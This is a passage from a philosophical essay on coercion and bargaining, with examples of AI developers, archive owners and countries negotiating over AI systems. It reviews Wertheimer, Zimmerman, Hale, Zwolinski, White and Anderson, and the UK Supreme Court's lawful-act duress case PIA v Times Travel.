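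Whether A also coerces B depends on B's position and on what A demands. If B saves copies of the model as it trains, it can restore yesterday's copy, improve its security and refuse A's demand. If B has spent most of its money on the training run and can't repeat it, it may have no reasonable choice but to accept a smaller share. B would find it much harder to claim this if A demanded that it remove a safeguard that protects other people, just as someone threatened with a beating can still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

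The third proposal, "we will not license our archive", comes from the owner of a large collection of documents. Suppose a deal would give the owner and a developer 100 points to divide, and without a deal the owner would have 20 and the developer 10. If the owner is free to refuse, it gets 55 points and the developer gets 45. If the developer is instead entitled to a licence at a standard fee, which would leave the owner with 30 and the developer with 40, then refusing the licence is a threat, and the owner's share falls to 45.

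The developer can't establish such an entitlement just by showing that it badly needs the archive. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* discusses a similar problem in medicine. A patient with a serious illness and no other source of treatment may accept conditions she dislikes to join a trial. The article argues that her choice can still be voluntary, and points out that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions.

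Zimmerman gives a case that is harder for the rights condition. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and we may suppose his demand is just, but Zimmerman still regards the proposal as a coercive threat. An archive owner that has supplied a developer for years, and will now renew only if the model's objective is changed, is in much the same position. The owner is making an offer under Wertheimer's test, unless the years of supply have given the developer a right to continued supply.

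### Do people judge force by moral standards?

Wertheimer's account would fit ordinary thinking better if people's judgments about whether someone was forced to act depended on their moral judgments. Phillips and Knobe (2009) tested whether they do in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, by giving short stories to people in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina.

In the first study, 52 people read about a captain whose ship would sink in a storm unless he made it lighter. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife overboard. Participants rated how much they agreed that he "was forced" to do so, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

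In the second study, which had 56 participants, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require the doctor to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her cured, but knows that the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes the patient but knows that the drug will kill her. The doctor obeys in both. Although the order and the rules were the same, agreement that the doctor was forced averaged 4.9 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when she died. A third study asked 60 people whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of not prescribing the drug, and agreement averaged 5.5 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when she died.

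Phillips and Knobe think that people see an action as forced when no other option seems open, and that moral judgments affect which options seem open. Suppose a captain must throw some cargo overboard to keep his ship from sinking. Letting the ship sink to save the cargo doesn't seem worth considering, so people regard that option as closed. If he must drown his wife to save the ship, refusing seems right, so people regard that option as open even though he would die.

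The samples were small and came from one place, and the paired stories differ in how much harm is done as well as in whether the act is wrong. The captain faces a storm and the doctor faces an order, and neither story varies whether somebody threatens to violate a right. The results therefore support a moral reading of Wertheimer's choice condition but don't test his rights condition.

Young and Phillips later extended this finding in *The paradox of moral focus* (2011), using a story in which a captain makes a sailor throw passengers overboard. People tended to judge that the captain had not forced the sailor when they focused on the sailor, but were more likely to agree that he had when they focused on the captain. If the same pattern holds for organisations, the public could say either that a company forced its partner to drop a safety restriction or that the partner dropped it freely,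 depending on whose conduct was in the news.

These findings don't show that coercion is a moral concept. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two kinds of explanation for such effects. Moral considerations may be part of how people understand force, or something else may distort a purely factual understanding of it. Phillips and Knobe prefer the first explanation. Zimmerman could accept the second and keep his factual account of coercion.

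People who disagree about what is right may also disagree about who forced whom. A survey in *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007), an essay in the libertarian forum Cato Unbound, is consistent with this. The survey went to 659 economists who had signed a statement in favour of raising the minimum wage, and 95 replied. More than half said that a minimum wage law is not coercive in any significant sense, although the state enforces it against employers who pay less. The response rate was low, and there was no comparison group of opponents.

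### Coercion by someone in the right

The economists' answer is awkward for anyone who thinks a law can be both coercive and justified. Wertheimer's test has the same difficulty when a police officer tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. If the gunman has no right to keep the weapon pointed at a crowd, the officer may not be threatening to violate any right, in which case the test implies that the officer isn't coercing him.

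One reply is to require only a presumptive wrong, which other considerations can outweigh. Shooting people is normally wrong, so the officer's threat counts as coercion, but the danger to the crowd justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some version of this as probably the most common view. Wertheimer can also appeal to the purpose for which people use the word. The handout includes legal requirements, such as compulsory seat belts, among the things people call coercion, and someone who uses the word this way need not be accusing the state of anything.

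Other philosophers avoid the problem by looking at the coercer instead of the recipient's baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes accounts of this kind, which consider what power a gunman has, what damage he could do and how likely he is to carry out his threat. By those standards, the officer and a robber can both coerce, and whether either should is a separate question.

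That separate question is the important one for the bargaining formula. Suppose a regulator will close a data centre unless the developer adds a safety limit to its model's objective. If the regulator has the right to do this, closure stays in the disagreement point under Wertheimer's test, and the regulator gets better terms. Someone who calls the closure coercive still has to decide whether to include it in the disagreement point.

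### Hale's challenge to property

Under Wertheimer's test, an owner's refusal to share counts as harmless because the owner has a right to refuse. In his 1923 essay *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the Columbia law professor Robert Hale questioned whether such rights provide a background free of coercion. He argued that property is a right to exclude other people, enforced by police and courts. A factory owner can therefore set terms that people who need to use the factory have to meet. Hale considered this coercion, carried out with the state's help. Workers coerced the owner in turn by withholding their labour. He argued that if public officials took control of the factory, this would change who exercised the coercion but not how much of it there was.

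Hale's argument matters for two of the three AI proposals, although he did not mean "coercion" as a criticism. An archive owner can gain from saying "we will not license" only if courts will stop the developer from copying the archive. A company that says "we will train our own model" relies on the state to protect its data centre and trade secrets. A legislature that allowed developers to train on published work without permission would immediately weaken the archive owner's position without changing the archive.

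In *Are markets coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that Hale's reasoning would count too many refusals as coercive. Like a property right, my right over my body lets me exclude others, is enforced by the state, and limits what others can do. So on Hale's view, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. A defender of Hale might answer that the law creates property but not our natural power over our own bodies. Zwolinski replies that Hale himself called withholding labour coercive, and that modern states enforce bodily rights at least as strictly as property. He adds that anyone who exempts natural powers is already making a moral judgement about which refusals are legitimate.

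Zwolinski traces the trouble to Hale's baseline. Hale compares people's options with those they would have under different laws. Every set of laws leaves somebody with fewer options than some other set would, so Hale has to conclude that the total amount of coercion is the same everywhere, including in Sweden and North Korea. Zwolinski calls this "baseline nihilism". It would make Hale's concept useless for separating legitimate walk-away options from coercive threats, since withholding an archive and corrupting a training run would both be coercive.

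This is a good reply to anyone who condemns a refusal merely because the law backs it. But it doesn't refute Hale's observation that the law gives the refusal its force, which Zwolinski accepts. He also rejects accounts that define coercion by rights, because they make ordinary market exchange non-coercive by definition. He proposes a factual test, under which coercion occurs wherever someone uses institutionally backed power to restrict another person's options. Its seriousness then depends on the importance of the lost options, the alternatives that remain and how directly the person is compelled. By these standards, withholding the only records suitable for training a medical AI would be more serious than withholding one of many newspaper archives.

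His definition fits muggers and secret saboteurs badly, since no institution backs them, although he treats mugging as a clear case of coercion. The parties also can't work out what to enter in the Nash formula from a judgement that some pressure is moderately serious. They could split the difference between 55 and 45 on the archive, but Zwolinski's three factors don't require this.

### Where nobody has settled the rights

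The most familiar objection to Wertheimer's test is that it is circular. People often call a proposal coercive to show that it is wrong, but under this test they first have to show that it would wrong the recipient. Zimmerman, who raised this objection in the dispute over wages, wants to explain the wrongness of coercion by what it does to the victim's freedom, without assuming an earlier wrong. He cites a similar argument by the philosopher John Harris about a bystander who could easily save a drunk man lying face down in a puddle. Harris argued that the bystander has a duty to help because the man will otherwise die.

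A defender of Wertheimer can reply that the test is meant to apply rights established elsewhere rather than to discover them, as a judge might find out who owns a car before deciding whether a demand for money in return for the keys is a threat. This works well if law or convention already settles what each party is owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Craig Carr, in which a coach tells a player to follow the game plan or leave the field. Nobody thinks the coach is interfering with the player's freedom in any interesting sense, because everyone in sport knows what coaches may do.

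Parties who bargain over the risks and benefits of a powerful AI may have no law or convention to consult. Suppose A is a country that can build such a system and B is a group of countries that can't. A says it will build the system alone unless B accepts its terms. If A builds it alone, A will have 50 points and B will have 10, partly because B's people would share the risk of an accident. If nobody builds it, each side will have 20. An agreement would give the two sides 100 points to divide. B has two-thirds of the combined population.

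| What B is owed | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection from the risk and no part of the benefits | (50, 10) | 70 | 30 |
| Freedom from a risk it has not accepted | (20, 20) | 50 | 50 |
| An equal share per person if A goes ahead | (20, 40) | 40 | 60 |

If B is owed nothing, A is only mentioning an alternative when it says it will build the system alone. If B has a right not to bear the risk without its consent, A is making a threat, and the baseline is a world in which nobody builds the system. If B has a right to an equal share per person, A may build alone, but only if B gets 40 of the 60 points that result. The threat would then be to keep the extra 30 points from B.

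Each side could apply Wertheimer's test without error and reach the answer it wanted. To choose a row in the table, they would have to agree on who may impose risks on whom and who has a claim to the benefits, which is a large part of what they are bargaining about. With the corrupted training run, the parties can settle who owns the computers before they discuss the AI's objective, but here there is no such earlier question to settle.

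Immanuel Kant thought that anyone without a common judge is in this position. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that what people acquire is theirs only provisionally until public law secures it, and that each may force the others to leave this condition. In the example, this would let B press A to accept an authority that decides what each side is owed, but it would not let B impose its own answer. A would probably object that agreeing to the authority already gives up most of its advantage.

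### Doing without the concept

Perhaps the parties should stop asking whether anyone is being coerced. Wright (2022) argues in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* that lawyers should stop asking this, because no idea of coercion is definite enough to be useful in any area of law. An Oregon statute makes it a crime to compel or induce someone to act through fear of unlawful physical injury, which Wright points out could literally cover a threat to step on someone's toes. American defendants who plead coercion generally have to show an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable chance to avoid it. Wright asks how far back a court should look for such a chance, and why it doesn't weigh the threatened harm against the seriousness of the crime. A threat of substantial property damage can be enough for a reduced sentence, but severe financial hardship can't, and Wright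 finds no obvious explanation for the difference.

Wertheimer's view that the conditions depend on the purpose could explain why a defence and a reduced sentence have different standards. It doesn't fully answer Wright, who thinks the standard is unclear even within a single area. But Wright wants courts to ask questions such as how bad the threatened harm was and whether the person could have escaped it, and Wertheimer's choice condition already raises similar questions.

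Parties to an AI bargain could follow Wright's advice by listing the acts that none of them may use as a walk-away option, without calling any of those acts coercive. They would probably agree quickly to list tampering with a training run and stealing a model. A and B would still disagree about whether to list building the system alone.

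## Offers from a party that has closed off the alternatives

A list of forbidden walk-away options covers what a party may do if the talks fail, but not what it did beforehand to remove the other side's alternatives. Suppose A offers B a share in its AI without mentioning sabotage. B would be worse off without the offer, so A isn't making a threat. But if B can't build its own AI because A bought up the chips, A is offering to relieve a weakness it created.

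Zimmerman developed his account of coercion for cases like this. He agrees that these proposals are offers but argues that some of them coerce anyway. In his account, an offer is coercive if it meets two conditions:

- **Feasibility:** there is another starting situation that the recipient would strongly prefer, and it is technologically and economically possible when the proposer makes the offer.
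- **Prevention:** the proposer is keeping the recipient out of that situation.

### The island

In Zimmerman's main example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker and abandons him on an island where the jobs are much worse than on the mainland. The next day he offers the worker a job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the only other factory on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. The worker prefers either job to starving, so both proposals are offers. Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because the kidnapper took the worker away from the better jobs.

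In *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), Zimmerman changed the story so that the second owner coerces too. The worker starts building a boat out of material that nobody owns, and the second owner's men smash it. The owner is now keeping the worker on the island, although he didn't bring him there. In another version, the owner expects an escape attempt and acquires all the unclaimed boat-building material first. Zimmerman counts this as prevention too, even though the owner destroys nothing.

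An owner who merely finds the worker stranded and offers him bad terms may exploit him but doesn't coerce him. Zimmerman suggests that a proposer exploits someone only if the proposer gets much more than the least he would have accepted, while the other person gets hardly more than the least she would have accepted. Suppose A would have 40 points without a deal and B would have 10. A 65/35 split between them isn't exploitative by this definition, because each gains 25. A final offer that left B with 12 would be exploitative, no matter how B came to be so weak.

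Zimmerman draws the same distinction between two sellers of penicillin who charge an outrageous price. One has quietly bought up the whole supply, and the other owns the only stock left after an accident destroyed the rest. The patient's need and the price are the same, but Zimmerman is inclined to say that the first seller coerces the patient and the second only exploits her. He leaves open whether exploiting someone is less bad than coercing her.

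### A test without moral premises

Both conditions are meant to be factual. To apply them to the island, we need to know whether the worker could have sailed home and who smashed the boat, but not whether he had a right to leave. Zimmerman also thinks a factual test better explains why coercion is wrong. On Nozick's view, the slave owner's proposal is coercive because the owner already has a duty not to beat the slave. A robber's threat is coercive even when measured against the normal course of events, so Nozick needs a second explanation for why the robber's coercion is wrong. Zimmerman prefers to explain both cases by saying that the coercer frustrates the victim's wish not to face the choice or uses her preferences as a mere tool for his own ends.

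An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article suggested a pair of cases that tests this claim. In one, a man steals a car that a woman owns and needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if she does an unpleasant job. In the other, she had stolen the car from him years earlier, and he takes it back before making the same offer. In both cases he removes her from a situation she strongly prefers, and the only important difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman admitted he was unsure about the second case, but he thought a good theory could overrule a few intuitions. A similar problem would arise if A recovered chips that B had stolen from it and then offered B a share in its AI. Many people would not let B claim the position it had while holding the stolen chips.

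### Does every owner prevent something?

The legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), argued that the prevention condition makes every offer coercive. An employer who offers Alexander $10,000 a week to teach also prevents him from writing cheques on the employer's bank account, which he would much prefer to teaching. To avoid this result, Zimmerman has to distinguish preventing a situation from merely not providing it.

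Alexander considered three ways to distinguish preventing the situation the recipient prefers from failing to provide it. The difference can't be between acting and failing to act, because the second factory owner acts when he keeps the worker out of his safe. If it depends on who has a right to what, the test is moral after all. The third way is to imagine the world without the proposer. If the recipient would then have had the situation she prefers, the proposer prevents it. Otherwise, he only fails to provide it.

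Zimmerman accepted something close to the third version, but added that the proposer must stop the recipient from making or obtaining the better situation by her own efforts or with other people's help. Stopping her from taking the proposer's own property isn't enough, which deals with the bank account and the safe. The two penicillin sellers do the same thing at the time of the offer, so he distinguished them by how they got their monopolies. A monopolist prevents others from having the resource only if he acted earlier to acquire all of it. If somebody gave him the whole supply, he at most exploits the buyer.

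Zimmerman also thought that Alexander's test, in which we imagine that the proposer doesn't exist, would miss some cases of prevention. Suppose a man plans to sell a factory he built, but refuses when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it as a cooperative. Without him there would be no factory, so by Alexander's test he prevents nothing. Zimmerman counts the refusal as prevention because the man would normally have made the sale.

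These changes clear most successful competitors of coercion. If A wins customers with a better product, B might have won them without A, but A hasn't stopped B from making a good product and looking for customers of its own. The changes are less helpful when both parties need something scarce. Alexander pointed out that if natural resources go to one person, the other can say he would have had them in the first person's absence, and if they are reallocated, the first person can make the same complaint. The same problem arises when there are only enough chips for one AI.

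We also have to decide how much to imagine away. Zimmerman noticed that in a perfectly competitive labour market, removing one employer's offer changes nothing, because the worker would get the same offer elsewhere. Removing the whole practice of offering the market wage might make a different economic system possible. If we remove only A's chip purchase, another company might have bought the chips, leaving B with none. If we remove every large developer's purchases, B gets its chips, but we then hold A responsible for what the whole industry did. Zimmerman saw no objection in principle to removing a whole practice if we can say what would have happened without it. In a bargain between A and B, removing A's purchase alone seems fairer, because B is asking only A to give up an advantage.

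### The offer or the earlier blocking

Scott Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, suspects that much of this dispute is about words. If an employer stops a worker from leaving the island and then offers him a job, the coercion seems to lie in stopping him. The employer takes advantage of that coercion by making the offer. We could then keep the rule that only threats coerce, and say that people sometimes use coercion to gain a bargaining advantage.

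It makes little difference to the Nash formula whether we call the blocking or the offer coercive, because either way the parties can set B's disagreement point at what B would have had without the blocking. But calling the blocking coercive, rather than the offer, works better for a smashed boat than for a purchase. Anderson's approach ties coercion to force, violence and similar means of disabling people, and a company that buys chips at the market price uses none of these and makes no conditional threat. So neither the purchase nor the offer may be coercive by itself. Zimmerman can still object to the two together, because the company first removed B's alternative and then profited from its absence.

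In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson observes that coercers rarely have power over others by accident. A robber, for example, has to get a gun, carry it and show it. This supports Zimmerman's interest in what the proposer did before making the offer, even if the two disagree about what to call it.

### Power that nobody had to create

McGregor (1988) argued in *Bargaining Advantages and Coercion in the Market* that other accounts of coercion overlook essential facts about how markets work. In her view, coercion in a market is the use of superior bargaining power, however the stronger party got it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account sets at least two conditions for having enough power to coerce. The weaker party must depend on the stronger, for instance because nobody else will deal with her, and the stronger party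 must have influence over whether she suffers a serious evil such as the loss of life, health or security. If the stronger party then takes advantage of this, it coerces her. The owner of the last penicillin therefore coerces his patient even if he got his monopoly by accident.

By this standard, A could coerce B even if A had bought only the chips it needed, but B would have to face something worse than lower profits. A hospital network that needed A's system to keep patients alive would have a better claim to have been coerced than a rival software company. Because McGregor doesn't compare the offer with a baseline, her account doesn't tell the parties what should replace B's 10 points. *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law* applies her account to contract law, where a court can refuse to enforce an agreement without working out what a fair bargain would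 have been.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, argues that there are two ideas of coercion, one of a wrong that may invalidate an agreement and one of something bad in a person's life. To illustrate the first, he compares two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine until the customer pays $50. One is private and charges a reasonable price, while the other is publicly funded, must dispense the medicine for free, and wants a bribe. Only the public pharmacist's customer could reasonably demand her money back because she was coerced. Since both pharmacists make the same demand, Garnett concludes that the difference lies in the customer's right to free medicine.

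Zimmerman might reply that the corrupt pharmacist withholds something he would normally hand over, like the man who refuses to sell his factory. That reply would fail if the pharmacist had always demanded bribes.

Coercion in Garnett's second sense is subjection to another person's will. Someone is coerced when she acts because she sees no other way to avoid something very bad, another person has deliberately put her in that position or made her believe she is in it, and that person's aims aren't simply her own. No right needs to be at stake. Suppose a buyer offers a desperately poor man $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price. The buyer didn't cause his poverty, but the offer makes selling the kidney his only way to escape starvation, and Garnett says that it coerces him. An offer of a million dollars would coerce him just as much, although it would be much harder to call exploitation.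 Zimmerman would not call either offer coercive, because the buyer hasn't blocked any other way for the man to escape starvation.

A second acceptable offer can end this kind of subjection. Garnett notes that a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer's will, because he can refuse either one. If another developer offered B a partnership on acceptable terms, B would no longer have to give A what A wanted. But Garnett's second sense is about how well human lives go, so it applies more naturally to a country's citizens than to a company.

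### When A has bought up the chips

In the earlier example, A would build its own AI without a deal, leaving A with 40 points and B with 10. Suppose that B could have built one too. Each party needs 10,000 chips, the chipmaker can supply only 20,000 this year, and A buys them all. If A had bought only the 10,000 it needed, each party would have had 40 points without a deal, and they would have split the AI's effort evenly. If the parties correct the disagreement point for A's purchase, the split depends on what B could have done with the chips, as the table shows.

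| What B could have done with 10,000 chips | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built its own AI | (40, 40) | 50 | 50 |
| Tried, with a 50% chance of success | (40, 25) | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Nothing, because it had no engineers | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |

In the second row, B has 40 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, which averages 25. Zimmerman might not call A's offer coercive here, because he compares the value of accepting the offer with the value of trying for the alternative, and a 65/35 deal gives B 35 points, more than that average. He also held that better terms make an offer less coercive. But the purchase still leaves B 7.5 points worse off, so parties who want to remove the effect of blocking would have to correct for it even when the offer isn't coercive.

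To show that A was blocking, B would first need evidence that it could have used the chips, such as funding, staff and a site with enough electricity. It would also need to show that A's purchases kept the chips from it. If a government's export controls would have stopped the sale anyway, A only found B weak. Zimmerman's cases suggest what else to look for:

- A left 10,000 chips in a warehouse, or bought more than its data centres could run.
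- A increased its order after learning of B's plans, like the factory owner who took all the boat-building material to forestall an escape.
- A normally sells or rents out spare chips but refused to deal with B.
- A's internal documents justify the cost by the effect on B.

A could answer that it trained its model on all 20,000 chips, ordered them before B entered the field, or would have bought the same number if B had never existed. The last answer matters most if blocking requires an intention. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and later offer a plea to possession. The first believes he can prove trafficking and thinks of the plea only after bringing the charge. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, but he couldn't say whether such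 an intention is always necessary.

A hard case remains, in which A uses every chip and knows that its order will shut B out. If the maker could supply only 10,000 chips, A and B could never both have built, so the even split from (40, 40) would not be available as a correction.

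## Threats to do what one has a right to do

Most of what the parties to an AI bargain could do if the talks failed is lawful. For example, they could end a contract, refuse a licence, hire away the other side's engineers, publish what they know about a flaw in its model, or buy chips even if that leaves a competitor with none. People don't usually object when a party mentions such an option. But many people would call it blackmail if a company found a flaw in a rival's model, which it was free to publish, and offered to keep quiet in exchange for a larger say over a shared system.

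### Judging the threat by the act

The simplest view is that a threat is wrong exactly when carrying it out would be wrong. Vinit Haksar argued along these lines in 1976 and Mitchell Berman in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Niko Kolodny, calls this the "inheritance" view. Like Wertheimer's rights condition, it depends on what the proposer is permitted to do, but it needs no baseline.

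Whether a threat is permissible seems to depend on whether the person making it may carry it out. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, supports this with two pairs of examples in which the demand is the same but only one of the threats is permissible. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. A private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, because he already has a duty to investigate.

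Courts sometimes allow threats to do what one has a right to do. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, a prosecutor offered Hayes five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forgery, and threatened to charge him as a habitual criminal if he didn't, which carried a life sentence. The US Supreme Court allowed the threat because the prosecutor was free to bring the extra charge.

In the earlier AI examples, both the view and Wertheimer's test allow A to say that it will build its own AI, but not to threaten to corrupt B's training run.

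### Blackmail and deterrence

Blackmail is the standard counterexample to the claim that one may threaten to do whatever one has a right to do. White imagines that Red knows about Gold's affair and would be within his rights to tell her spouse. It still seems wrong for Red to demand money for his silence. In another example, a man threatens to burn the only copy of his book manuscript unless someone goes out with him. He has a right to burn it, but he shouldn't make the threat.

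A deterrent threat may be permissible even when carrying it out isn't. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, writes that a military commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, even though it would ordinarily be wrong to retaliate that way. Some people think the same about nuclear deterrence. Two countries with powerful AI systems could be in this position if each threatened to black out the other's cities in response to an attack on its data centres.

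A supporter of the inheritance view could reply that there is only a presumption against threatening to do wrong, and that preventing a war outweighs it. White accepts a weaker principle, on which an act's wrongness is enough to create a presumption against threatening it, but a threat can also be wrong for other reasons. The presumption explains how deterrence can be permissible, but not why blackmail is wrong.

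The demand seems to matter in both cases. If Red tells Gold to confess to her spouse or he will tell the spouse himself, White doesn't find Red's threat objectionable in the same way. The commander may be demanding only that the enemy not start a war, which it shouldn't do anyway. Lord Atkin similarly said in a 1937 English blackmail case that what a person has to justify "is not the threat, but the demand" (quoted in vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress*).

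The inheritance view also has to explain how wrongness passes from the act to the threat, since threatening to punch someone doesn't hurt him. Sachs (2013), in *Why Coercion Is Wrong When It's Wrong*, argues that people who threaten to do wrong give themselves a motive to do it. For instance, a government that has publicly threatened a developer may carry out the threat to avoid looking weak. But this can't explain why blackmail is wrong, because Red would do nothing wrong by telling Gold's spouse. It also has trouble explaining a case that White uses against Haksar, in which Gray makes Black obey her by threatening to hurt Blue. Gray seems to wrong Black too, although only Blue would get hurt.

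### Why the condition might be wrong

Grant Lamond locates the wrong in the proposer's intention. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he says that someone who makes a coercive threat proposes an action "because it is unwelcome to the recipient". Red couldn't charge Gold for silence if Gold didn't mind her spouse finding out. A car buyer who says she will go to another dealer has her own reason to go, since she might get a better deal there. In the threat stage of Nash's model, each party chooses its threat partly for the harm it does to the other, so Lamond would ask both parties to justify their threats.

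The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people may sometimes deliberately put others at a disadvantage without having to justify it. For example, seating a social rival between two dreary dinner guests isn't nice, but it violates nobody's rights. Lamond doesn't think a justification is especially hard to find. But then the verdict on most commercial threats will depend on what counts as a good justification, which the proposer's intention doesn't settle.

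Japa Pallikkathayil's account starts from consent. A robbery victim is entitled to keep both her money and her life. The robber takes that option away, so when she hands over the money she isn't exercising her authority over it, and she hasn't really consented. More generally, Pallikkathayil objects to pressure that works only because the proposer threatens something the recipient should be able to veto. An employee has no right to veto his dismissal for arriving late, so an employer may threaten it.

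White doubts that losing an option you are entitled to is enough to undermine consent. If a property appraiser breaks a promise to come on Tuesday and asks to come on Monday instead, you can still validly agree. He also doubts that a threat always takes away something you are entitled to. Suppose I threaten to pour beer on your head if you sit at the bar. You can no longer sit there and stay dry, but you would lose the same option if I took the last stool, which I am allowed to do. Pallikkathayil's account has the same difficulty with blackmail as the inheritance view, because Gold has no right to veto what Red tells her spouse.

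In White's own account, a coercer makes the victim responsible for something that should be the coercer's responsibility. A robber should make sure that he doesn't shoot anyone, but by making the shooting depend on whether his victim hands over her wallet, he leaves it to her to prevent it. This explains why a threat differs from a warning. If a friend tells you that Ralph punches people who mention his nose, you also have to watch what you say, but your friend isn't making you responsible for what he himself does.

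The idea also applies to threats to do something permissible. The man with the manuscript leaves it to somebody else to stop him from ruining his career. Red has to decide whether telling Gold's spouse would do enough good to justify the pain it would cause. If Red demands money, he leaves that decision to Gold, who will base it on whether Red's silence is worth the price. If Red demands a confession, he may well have considered the question and concluded that the spouse ought to know. The account therefore distinguishes between the two demands, even though Red could back either with the same threat.

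White uses an example to answer the objection that the victim never really becomes responsible for what the coercer does. A robber threatens to shoot a bystander unless you hand over your wallet. If you refuse and the bystander dies, the robber is mainly to blame, but people could fairly criticise you for caring more about your cash than about the bystander's life. It is harder to say which decisions a person must make on their merits. A shopkeeper, for example, lets his customers decide whether he parts with his bread, and nobody minds. White limits the point about judgement to acts that need a moral justification, such as exposing an affair, so the parties have to agree on which acts those are before they can use his test.

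Kolodny, like Garnett, objects to one person's being subject to another's will, a concern we miss if we look only at the threatened act. A conditional threat can direct the victim to do something even if the threatened act is permissible, whereas an unconditional threat, such as "I will break your finger the first chance I get", may be frightening but doesn't direct the victim to do anything. It is hard to object to such direction without objecting to every incentive. A. J. Julius, whose concerns are similar, proposes a general ban on deliberately giving people reasons to do what they would otherwise have no sufficient reason to do. White thinks this goes too far, because it would seem to forbid a coach from making players run laps if they are late for practice.

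### A government and a customer

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects to starting from a proposal and asking what is wrong with it, as all these accounts do. He calls the usual approach since Nozick the "pressure" approach, because it treats coercion as a way of changing the advantages and disadvantages of somebody's choices. He prefers an older "enforcement" approach, in which coercion means using a power to determine what others can do, typically by force or the threat of it. His main examples are police, criminal law, robbers and the Mafia.

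A bookseller can demand a huge price for a first edition from a collector who feels her life is incomplete without it. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson argues that Nozick's conditions on the coercer don't distinguish this bookseller from an armed robber, since both attach an unwelcome result to refusal. The difference is that the robber has a gun. A child with a water pistol can make the same demand as the robber and believe it will work, but he can't coerce anybody.

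This lets us distinguish a government acting as a customer from one using state power. A ministry that threatens to buy another model unless a developer drops a use restriction is doing what any large customer could do. But if it threatens to seize the developer's computers or prosecute its managers, it is using a power that customers don't have. A government can do both at once, which matters in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Enforcement also doesn't require a proposal to anyone in particular. A criminal law that has been in force for years may have shaped a model's specification from the first draft, and it would be hard to say which of the developer's choices it changed.

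Anderson's approach is less helpful for analyzing private economic power. Philosophers who take the pressure approach commonly count blackmail as coercion, along with a dry cleaner's refusal to return a customer's laundry unless she pays an unjust extra $10. Neither threat involves force, so each is at best a marginal case for Anderson.

### Lawful-act duress in English law

English courts face the same problem when someone asks them to cancel a contract he signed because the other side threatened a lawful act. The leading decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost only the airline's tickets, and the airline ran the only direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. Several agents claimed the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice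 to end Times Travel's contract, and three days later it cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The contract allowed both steps. The airline then offered a new contract that restored the tickets if Times Travel gave up its claims to past commission. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), refusing would have put the agent out of business, so it signed.

Times Travel later tried to cancel the new contract and recover the commission. It had to show that the airline's pressure was illegitimate, that the pressure caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Only the legitimacy of the pressure was in dispute before the Supreme Court. The trial judge had sided with Times Travel and the Court of Appeal with the airline. All five Supreme Court judges found for the airline. They agreed that a threat to do something lawful can be duress, but disagreed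 about the test for when it is.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, found two situations in which English courts had granted relief. In one, someone uses his knowledge of a crime by the victim or the victim's close relative to get a benefit for himself. In an 1866 case, for example, a bank hinted that it would prosecute a man's son for forgery unless the father took on the debt. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to weaken the claimant's position, and then makes the claimant give up the claim. For example, the owners of a ship called the Cenk K had promised it to one customer but chartered it to another. They assured the first customer that they would provide a substitute and pay for its losses. When it was too late for the customer to find another ship, they refused to supply the substitute unless the customer waived its claims.

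Lord Hodge thought the airline had only driven a hard bargain as a monopoly supplier. English law has no general duty of good faith in making contracts and no rule against unequal bargaining power. He thought Parliament, not the courts, should regulate monopolies.

Lord Burrows proposed a more definite test, which the UK Supreme Court set out in its press summary. A demand backed by a lawful threat is unjustified if it meets two conditions:

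- The party making the demand has deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to it.
- That party doesn't genuinely believe that it is owed what it claims or, if it wants the other side to waive a claim, that it has a defence to the claim.

The first condition resembles Zimmerman's idea that an offer can be coercive if the proposer has closed off the alternatives. The airline met this condition by cutting the tickets. But the trial judge had found that the airline genuinely believed it didn't owe the disputed commission, so it hadn't made the demand in bad faith.

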